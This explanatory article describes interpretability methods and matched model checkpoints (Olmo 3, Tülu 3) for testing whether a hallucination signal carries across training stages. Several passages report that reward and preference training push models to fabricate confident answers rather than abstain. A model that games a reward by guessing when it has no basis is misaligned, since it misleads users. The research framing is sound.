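# Comparing base, instruct and reasoning checkpoints to test whether a hallucination mechanism transfers

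## Training stages, hallucination claims and the tools used to test them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights, and developers save the weights at several points as checkpoints. A model family usually includes a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruct model, which further training has made into an assistant. Many families now also include a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. All of these models sometimes hallucinate, which means they give a confident answer that is false or that nothing in their training or the prompt supports.

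Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have found internal signals that seem to influence when a model hallucinates. They usually find these signals in a single checkpoint. It takes separate experiments to test whether the same signal exists in the model family's other checkpoints and has the same effect there.

### What counts as a hallucination

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. A hallucination is, at its core, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. The word "unsupported" widens the concept slightly to include correct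 guesses. A model that invents a birthday and happens to get the right day has still answered without any basis, although most tests will mark the answer correct.

Surveys differ on what counts as a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) adds logical fallacies as a further category. When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to count reasoning errors separately. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained everything needed to answer it correctly, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. But reasoning cannot recover a person's birthday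 if it was never in the training text. If a test mixes the two kinds of question, a reasoning model can look less prone to hallucination simply because it counts better.

Deliberate falsehood also differs in that the model can produce the correct answer but outputs something else, for instance because the prompt tells it to play a liar. Without that instruction, it gives the correct answer. In the cases that matter here, the model has no correct answer to give. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that often contradict one another when the question is repeated. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

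### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining rewards the model for predicting text. At each step the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The model learns grammar and spelling well because they recur constantly, but a fact that appears only once offers no pattern to learn. In a stylised setting with error-free data, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a base model should hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of them. Pretraining favours "I don't know" only where the training text contains it. Base models are nevertheless often well calibrated, meaning that answers they give 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A base model may therefore contain information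 about its uncertainty before it has learned to act on it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss but applies it to example answers. It rewards the model for reproducing the demonstrated answer, whether or not the model had any basis for it. How the examples answer unfamiliar questions therefore strongly affects what the model learns to do with them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions with different labels. When unfamiliar questions were labeled with their true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they were labeled "I don't know", it said "I don't know" instead. A third version was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but these were not linked to unfamiliarity, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. Including enough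 refusals in the data was therefore not sufficient, because they also had to be attached to questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

SFT can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that hallucination rises linearly as a model learns fine-tuning examples with new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect while counting only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. The study trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

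SFT may cause hallucination by teaching the model always to answer, by filling limited capacity with new facts, or by adding facts that interfere with similar ones already stored. Kaplan and colleagues favour interference, because invented names that resembled real ones caused forgetting, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The distinction matters for tracing a mechanism because a habit of always answering could override an internal signal that the model doesn't know the answer and leave that signal intact, whereas interference changes which facts the model can recall.

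Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. As *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) sets out, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[(s₊ − s₋) − (r₊ − r₋)])

Here s₊ and s₋ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the better and the worse answer, and r₊ and r₋ are the same log-probabilities under a frozen reference model. β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model lowers its loss by favouring the better answer more strongly than the reference does.

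The effect of preference training on unanswerable questions depends on how the preferred answers are chosen. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers, so preference training can reward fabrication over admitting ignorance. *The Reasoning Trap* instead used pairs in which honest abstention was the preferred answer whenever a task needed a tool the model did not have. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence less reliable, but the rejected answer to its trivia questions was always an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer any answer to none. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards.

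Some evidence does not point towards overconfidence. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after every stage of an open training recipe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 46.8 to 56.1. The score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about entities, stayed at 29.3. This looks more like a change in which answer the model selects than in what it can recall.

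In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and receives a fixed reward for each one that an automatic check confirms. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the checker as a deterministic rule that replaces the learned reward model of earlier methods. Tülu 3 applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions that a program can verify. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that small training run a precursor of modern reasoning models.

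An answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0, so answering never earns less than declining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with this reward on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined none of a set of unanswerable word problems and 1% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusal on those, the refusal rates rose to 79% and 70%. The increase on factual questions is striking because the training contained only mathematics. However, both test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so the results don't show whether the model also declines questions it could answer.

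Studies disagree on whether full reasoning pipelines raise hallucination overall. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites one study in which SFT followed by RLVR reduced hallucination and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it, even after SFT.

### Tools for looking inside

Suppose a model is asked "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" The second player does not exist. The model splits each question into tokens and keeps a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds its result to them. After layer 10, the vector at "Brown" is the token's starting vector plus what the first ten layers added. It can reflect "Wilson", because layers copy information forward from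 earlier tokens, but not "born", which comes later.

A linear probe tests whether such vectors contain a given piece of information. A researcher might record the vector x at the last token of 1,000 names that the model can give correct facts about and 1,000 that it cannot, and then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the formula also correctly sorts names not used in the fitting, the vectors contain information that separates the two groups, though the model may not use it.

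A difference-of-means direction is even simpler because it needs no fitting. It is the average vector for known names minus the average vector for unknown names. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for known names and (1, 1) for unknown names, the direction would be (2, 0).

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its activation measures how much of its direction the vector contains. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one latent that is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

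To learn whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to alter that signal and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on the LeBron James question, store the vector at "James" after some layer, and use it to replace the vector at "Brown" while the model processes the other question. If the output moves towards LeBron James's birth date, that layer and position carry information that the answer depends on.

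Ablation removes the part of an activation vector x that lies along a direction d. If d has length 1, the new vector is x − (x·d)d, so removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model then stops declining questions about invented players, the direction was contributing to the refusals. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to get x + αd, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the same vector (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). Adding a large enough multiple of any direction will disturb a model, so careful studies also steer with random directions for comparison.

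### Measuring separation and similarity

Probes and latents assign each example a score, and two measures describe how well the scores separate two classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information and 1 when they separate the classes completely. The measure d' is the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by the scores' common within-class standard deviation.

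If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal variance, each measure determines the other. Draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference has mean d' and standard deviation √2, in the same units, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A d' of 1 gives about 0.76 and a d' of 2 about 0.92. In one small instruct model, Ferrando and colleagues separated correct from incorrect answers with a single latent at an AUROC of 0.732, which under these assumptions corresponds to a d' of about 0.88. The two groups of scores still overlap heavily at that level.

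Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In high-dimensional spaces, the values expected by chance are small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a value of 0.3 between directions from two checkpoints is far from chance, even though the directions are still more than 70 degrees apart.

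### A signal for familiar names

The running example here is the finding that, at the last token of a name, a model's residual stream carries a signal that indicates whether the model knows the entity, and that this signal influences whether the model answers or declines. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. If researchers push the signal towards "known" for an unknown entity such as Wilson Brown, a model that would have declined may invent a birth date. The claim has three parts (the signal, its location and its effect on behaviour), and each can fail separately in another checkpoint. The same holds for claims about other model components, such as individual neurons whose activity accompanies hallucination.

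Ferrando and colleagues found the signal in base versions of Google's Gemma 2 and could use it to alter refusals in the chat versions. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the mechanism also transfers at the next training stage. A base model may carry the signal but rarely refuse, because pretraining did little to encourage refusals. Song and colleagues measured a near-total loss of refusals after RLVR, but refusal counts cannot show whether the signal disappeared or remained intact while later layers stopped turning it into a refusal.

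SFT on new material can also teach a model names that the base model did not know and make it forget names it did, so labels of known and unknown names made for one checkpoint can be wrong for the next. How much the model forgets depends partly on which layers are trained. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions, the model kept 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set. When they used the same data to update only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, accuracy was 78%.

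There is some reason to expect mechanisms to persist across training stages. Hu and colleagues cite work finding that the layers most important for mathematics stay largely fixed after pretraining, and that directions for backtracking (returning to an earlier step) already exist in base models. But those results concern reasoning, where reinforcement learning rewards the model for using abilities it already has. If the reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the model gets no reward for using a signal of ignorance, so whether that signal survives has to be tested directly.

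## What it means for a mechanism to transfer

Before testing whether a signal of ignorance survives a training stage, researchers have to decide what counts as survival. To do that, they need to divide the claim into more specific parts than signal, location and effect.

### The parts of a mechanism claim

A complete claim about a mechanism specifies a behaviour, the information it depends on, where and along which direction the model represents that information, which components write and read it, and how it affects the answer.

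In the entity-recognition example, the behaviour is declining to answer questions about unknown players, films, songs and cities, and the information is whether the model knows the entity. To check this interpretation, Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the latents for unknown entities were active more often on those titles. The signal at the last token of the name is clearest in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the separation between known and unknown names peaks around layer 9 and then levels off.

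The components that read the signal include attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Some heads move facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" reduced that attention even for known names. Ferrando and colleagues did not identify the components that write the signal. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals.

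This experiment tested only some of these parts across checkpoints. The researchers took the direction from the base model and counted refusals in the chat model, but they analyzed attention on factual-recall prompts rather than on the questions they used to count refusals. They also steered at both the name and the tokens after the question, with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, so the steering result does not show that the signal acts at the name alone. The removal result is stronger evidence because it shows that the chat model's own refusals depend on something along the base model's direction.

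### From a working probe to a shared mechanism

Arguments for transfer often take the following form, where A is the source checkpoint and B the target:

1. A probe from A works on B.
2. So B carries the same information in the same direction.
3. So B uses that information.
4. So the mechanism is the same in A and B.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, come close to this argument. They trained sparse classifiers on instruct models and found that fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons were enough to predict hallucinated answers. The same classifiers, applied unchanged to the six corresponding base models, scored above chance on all three question sets. In most of the models, instruction tuning also changed the selected neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. They conclude that tuning largely preserves existing hallucination circuits. However, their evidence for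 the base models consists of classifier scores and weight comparisons, and they did not intervene on a base model.

A frozen probe can work on B even when B's own best direction is different. If B's two classes lie 3 standard deviations apart along that best direction, a probe using it has an AUROC of 0.98. A frozen probe that points 60 degrees away still captures half of that distance, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If the noise is equal in all directions, the frozen probe's d' is 1.5 and its AUROC is 0.86. That score looks like a success on its own, but refitting the probe on B would show that B's own direction reaches 0.98.

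It also doesn't guarantee that the information is the same. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on six types of task in five instruct models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the type of task used for training and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it usually ranked right and wrong answers in reverse. A classifier may therefore rely on some feature of the questions it was trained on. If researchers use the same questions for both checkpoints, that feature is present in both, and a hallucination signal seems to transfer. However, the result does not show that every subject has its own signal, because the six tasks also differ in format and Gao and colleagues' trivia classifiers worked on biomedical questions.

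Showing that B uses the information requires an intervention on B. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the predictive neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. Other neurons may carry copies of the same information, but the result shows that neurons can predict hallucination well without the answers depending on them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, report a small but statistically significant effect. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. But zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons they chose. Models can also leave information about truth unused. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found base models whose answers did not use the truth of negated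 statements, although probes could read it almost perfectly.

Even if B uses the information, the mechanism may differ. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. An ablation can show that a component matters, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same effect. To establish its role, researchers have to state the operation they think it performs and test for the other effects that operation should have.

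Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, shows how checkpoints can produce the same responses through different computations. The method divides a base model and its fine-tuned descendant into lower and upper layers and runs all four combinations. For each one, it measures how strongly the output favours the descendant's preferred token over an alternative, in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). Let Δ_base be the gain from inserting the descendant's upper layers above the base model's lower layers, and Δ_desc the gain from inserting them above the descendant's own lower layers. The interaction is

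C = Δ_desc − Δ_base

If C is near zero, the change in the upper layers works about equally well on either model's lower layers. If C is positive, the change works better on the descendant's lower layers.

Zhou then trained two versions of the same base model to give identical responses in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to meaningless codes. Both produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 higher in Llama 3.1 8B. Some difference is unsurprising, since the two versions had to recognise different cues, but nobody could have detected it from the responses alone. Two checkpoints that decline the same questions could also differ in ways their responses don't show.

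### Three kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence is relevant to a different part of the claim. The native baseline shows how well the same test works when researchers derive everything from the target checkpoint.

| Evidence | What researchers manipulate | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Native baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Nothing inside the model; they apply a classifier to its activations | The target carries information that separates the classes, at least partly along the source's direction if the probe is frozen | That the target uses the information | A probe refitted on the target |
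| Causal replication | The corresponding component or activation in the target, which they patch or ablate | The target's behaviour depends on that component | Which operation the component performs, or that no other component could replace it | The same intervention on the component that a fresh search of the target finds |
| Steering efficacy | The target's activations, to which they add the source's direction | The target's later layers respond to that direction | That the target normally produces the signal itself | A direction derived from the target, with random directions as a further control |

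These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, derived a direction for refusing harmful requests from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used it in the Tülu 3 SFT version. Steering with it on harmless prompts raised refusals from 1% to 85%, compared with 100% for the SFT model's own direction. But ablating it on harmful prompts left refusals at 99%, whereas ablating the SFT model's own direction cut them to 79%. The base direction therefore appears to transfer well if judged only by steering, but not at all if judged only by ablation. The later layers evidently respond to the direction when it is added, although the model can refuse without it.

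A direction that steers a model well can also make a poor probe. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, where they found this for a backtracking direction used to steer a reasoning model.

The case for transfer is much stronger when different tests agree. Du and colleagues also tested a truthfulness direction from the same base model. When they used it as a probe on the instruct model, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the native baseline on six datasets. When they used it to switch the model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE", its effect was within 0.04 of the native direction's, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. These results are good evidence that the two models share a direction for judging statements, but the experiment did not test whether the model invents facts in its own answers.

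### Hard cases

A base model may carry the entity signal but never decline a question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) emphasises that philosophical accounts of explanation treat a mechanism and the behaviour it explains as interrelated. On that view, this model has no mechanism for declining, although it has a signal that later training can use. The information and its location may transfer to later checkpoints, but the link to refusal is new. To see what the signal does in the base model, researchers need to measure something the model already does, such as how strongly its attention heads attend to a name when it recalls a fact.

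In other cases, two checkpoints behave alike but researchers find different components in each. Part of that difference may come from the search method. Cavus and colleagues repeated their neuron selection five times on resampled data from a single model. The average overlap between selections, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), was only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Of the 22 neurons they selected in that model, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected, so small changes in the data could easily swap one for another.

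Repeating the search within one checkpoint is a necessary control for interpreting the overlap between checkpoints. Cavus and colleagues compared neurons found in Gemma 3 4B on trivia with neurons found in MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family, on biomedical questions. The overlap was 0.231. Within Gemma alone, the overlap between trivia and biomedical questions was only 0.286. These figures are rough because each set had about ten neurons, but they suggest that most of the mismatch came from the change of questions rather than the change of model.

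Transfer can also be one-way. Du and colleagues copied internal states for true and false statements between base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. They attribute this to post-training keeping the old representations usable while developing new ones. They report the opposite pattern for refusing harmful requests. The refusal direction from a post-trained model works in the base model, but the one from the base model has little effect in the instruct model.

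Identity is symmetric, so a claim that two checkpoints share the same mechanism needs transfer tests in both directions. Successful transfer from the earlier checkpoint to the later one shows only that the later checkpoint can still use what the earlier one represents. If the earlier checkpoint lacks the behaviour, even tests in both directions may not establish whether the mechanism is the same.

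### How strict identity should be

According to the functional view, two checkpoints share a mechanism if components in each play the same role, even if their positions differ. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats function as the minimal standard and adds that circuits can also correspond in their position, when they develop in training, how they relate to other components, and their configuration in weight space. Trott tested timing and position on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using small Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. The heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but often in different layers. Trott grants that function is probably the only strictly necessary criterion, but argues that the other correspondences add confidence that two circuits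 are the same mechanism.

The functional view has a weakness: if "the same role" meant only the same output, too many mechanisms would count as identical. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a stricter definition, in which two algorithmic descriptions are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They built 600 small models that use six known algorithms to detect whether a list is a permutation, all with at least 96% accuracy. A score from 0 to 1, based on how similar the models' internal representations were, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Functional identity can therefore be a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it without relying on outputs alone.

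The component view requires the same heads, neurons or directions to implement the mechanism in each model. This is reasonable within a lineage, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron has a definite predecessor. It makes little sense between independently trained models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) supports the component view with a circuit for entity tracking, the task of following which object is where in a text. The base model's circuit persisted in three fine-tuned models and kept its function, although their circuits also had additional components.

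The component view assumes that each checkpoint has one circuit to compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption in networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation, and found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behaviour. They also found several algorithms that fitted one network, so the functional view has the same problem. Large language models may be less ambiguous on some tasks, but nobody can check every alternative in models of that size.

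Which view to use depends on the researcher's goal. If the goal is to predict whether a reasoning model will also answer questions about invented people because it fails to use a signal that it doesn't know them, it is enough for some signal to play the same role. If the goal is to reuse a probe as a monitor or to edit particular neurons, the same components have to play the same role, since a tool built for layer 10 is useless if the signal has moved to layer 14. The component test is a sensible place to start because matched checkpoints make it easy to run. If that test fails, the mechanism may still transfer in the functional sense, but finding out requires a fresh search of the target checkpoint.

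## How Olmo, Tülu and other releases supply matched checkpoints

Neurons correspond only between checkpoints with a common ancestor, so the most useful set for testing transfer is a matched triple of base, instruct and reasoning checkpoints. The three share an architecture and pretrained weights, and their developers documented the later training. Few developers release all of this, and the lineage of some well-documented families (which checkpoint each later one started from) is easy to misread.

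### What stays fixed and what still varies

The three checkpoints in a matched triple have the same layer sizes and neuron positions, and they split a question into the same tokens. Layer 10 at "Brown" in "Wilson Brown" is therefore the same location in all three. The checkpoints also started from the same pretrained weights, so any difference between them comes from training after they separated.

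Post-training usually changes, simultaneously, the data, the objective, the number of updates and the chat format (the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins). In the Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI, the instruct model learns from about 2.2 million example answers during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then from about 260,000 preference pairs during direct preference optimization (DPO). If a signal weakens between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the cause could be the new objective or the text in the preference pairs.

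Even the tokenizer can change slightly between checkpoints. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the instruct model has special tokens for calling tools, while the reasoning model treats the same markers as ordinary text. Both models tokenize questions about invented players the same way, but they may tokenize prompts that offer tools differently.

The base model may also have seen more than ordinary text, because developers now often end pretraining with mid-training, a short stage on selected data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this stage, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The mid-training data for the earlier OLMo 2 also contained instructions. A signal of ignorance in the Olmo 3 base model could therefore come from question-and-answer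 examples. The checkpoint from before mid-training is public, so researchers can look for the signal there too.

### The effect of a stage and the effect of its objective

The difference between two consecutive checkpoints is the effect of the whole stage as the developers ran it. It cannot be attributed to the objective alone, because results for the same objective vary widely between families. For example, DPO left the PopQA score of Tülu 3 8B unchanged but raised that of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 16.5 to 20.7. RLVR then lowered the Olmo score to 14.1.

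Measuring the effect of the training objective requires runs that start from the same checkpoint and use, as far as possible, the same data. Ettinger and colleagues came close to this with a development version of the 7B reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Starting from that model, continued SFT on the preferred answers from their DPO data lowered the average to 64.5. DPO from the same starting point, with each of those answers paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9, so the gain evidently did not come from the preferred answers alone.

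The starting checkpoint matters too. The researchers also ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. The average score rose from 70.1 to 71.9 for the SFT checkpoint and from 72.7 to 74.1 for the DPO checkpoint. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the SFT checkpoint's score fell from 45.8 to 42.7, while the DPO checkpoint's rose from 48.6 to 50.2. Each figure comes from a single run, and the training problems differed slightly because the researchers filtered out those that were easy for each starting checkpoint. The GPQA difference may be noise, but it is a reason to always report the starting checkpoint alongside an RLVR result.

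Developers also select which checkpoints to release. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that they preferred when they tried it. They then chose the final model based on its scores, the length of its answers and their own impressions. Researchers who want to isolate the RLVR stage therefore need to confirm which DPO candidate the final model came from.

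After publishing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The two checkpoints differ mainly in the number of updates, so the pair is well suited to testing whether a mechanism that persists through some reinforcement learning also persists through much more of it.

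### The main lineages

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The checkpoint after each stage is public, as are the post-training data and code. Meta's pretraining data isn't public, so nobody can look up how often a particular name appears in it. Because Meta also controls access to the base weights, *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) began its Tülu comparisons at the SFT checkpoint.

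OLMo 2 applies the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. With *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the pretraining and post-training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters and go from base through SFT and DPO to RLVR, which some sizes receive in several rounds. The family has no separate reasoning model, so it supplies only the base and instruct checkpoints for a three-way comparison. The 7B base model is the average of three mid-training runs that saw the data in different orders, so it is not the final checkpoint of any single run. This matters when researchers place it at the end of a series of training checkpoints.

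Olmo 3 supplies all three members, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a further branch at 7 billion. Its checkpoints descend from one another as follows:

- Base → Think SFT → Think DPO → Think
- Think SFT → Instruct SFT → Instruct DPO → Instruct
- Base → RL-Zero

Think is the reasoning model, and RL-Zero is a group of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. The release includes the base model's intermediate checkpoints, the checkpoints after each later stage, and the code, logs and data for every stage. Both the 9 trillion tokens of source text for pretraining and the 6-trillion-token mixture selected from them are public. Researchers studying the entity signal can therefore count how often a name occurs in the text before they label it known or unknown.

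Apertus is another model family with public pretraining data, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated its base models after 12, 13.5 and 15 trillion tokens, and also tested its instruct models. Its developers pretrained it separately from Olmo, so researchers can use it to test whether a finding from Olmo holds in another family, but they have to find the mechanism again in Apertus.

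Newer releases do not necessarily include every post-training stage. Kou and colleagues found ten lineages with every stage public, all from OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 or Zephyr, an older 7B model. They could compare only the base and finished versions of the newer Qwen3.5 models. Releases can also change after publication. K2-V2's developers uploaded an updated pretraining checkpoint for the fully open 70B family in January 2026, so a study should record the exact version of the weights as well as the model's name.

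### Why Olmo 3 Instruct is not free of reasoning training

Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT, which had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning. The developers chose this order because it worked better. In a test with an intermediate 7B version, starting from Think SFT raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Readers could miss the Instruct models' reasoning training if they went only by the names Base, Instruct and Think, or by the models' answers, which are brief and show no trace of the reasoning format.

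Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, illustrate how much the order of training stages matters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On average over 15 tasks, diversity was 38% of the base model's level after Think SFT and 62% after Instruct SFT. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct stage raised diversity. Comparing each checkpoint only with the base would wrongly suggest that both stages reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues describe the three branches as parallel, but they also report this starting point and interpret the increase as a partial recovery.

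The same mistake is easy to make with a hallucination mechanism. Suppose that amplifying a signal of ignorance causes refusals in the base model but has no effect in Instruct or Think. Counting these as two independent losses could be wrong, because Think SFT could equally have lost the effect first and passed that change on to both later models. Testing Think SFT would show which happened. If amplifying the signal still causes refusals there, each branch must have lost the effect separately.

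In Olmo 3, the clean comparisons are between a checkpoint and its direct parent. Comparing Base with Think SFT shows the effect of the reasoning examples, and comparing Think SFT with Instruct SFT shows the effect of retraining that model to answer directly. Comparing Instruct with Think can show what their separate later training did differently, but not what a model would be like without any reasoning training. That would require an instruct model trained straight from the base. The developers trained one for the comparison above (it averaged 44.5), but they do not list it among the released models. Since the SFT data and code are public, other researchers could train their own.

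### What RL-Zero adds

In Think, reinforcement learning comes after SFT and DPO, so a difference between Base and Think could come from any of the three. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. It has separate 7B versions trained with rewards for mathematics, code, precise instructions or a mixture of tasks. Ettinger and colleagues removed from the reward data material that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training text. If a refusal mechanism works in the base model but not in RL-Zero, reinforcement learning alone was enough to disrupt it.

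If the mechanism survives in RL-Zero, the result is harder to interpret, because RL-Zero stays much closer to the base model than Think does. The mechanism may survive simply because the training changed little. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL-Zero keeps 93% of the base model's diversity, compared with 38% for Think. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero versions answered between 49% and 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero has also had some exposure to reasoning, since its base model saw written-out reasoning during mid-training.

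Another useful contrast keeps the weights fixed and changes only the format. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think checkpoints answer without reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but diversity did not recover. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the weights, not the format. The same check could show whether a reasoning model fails to use a signal of ignorance because of its training or because it writes a long passage before it answers. The models were not trained to answer this way, though, so the unfamiliar format may cause some of the change.

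### Why Llama 3.1 Instruct is not a later Tülu

Tülu 3 SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the pretrained weights of Llama 3.1 8B and share its architecture. Meta trained its instruct model with its own data, independently of Tülu, so the three checkpoints are not consecutive training stages, although their names can give that impression. The next checkpoint after Tülu 3 SFT is Tülu 3 DPO.

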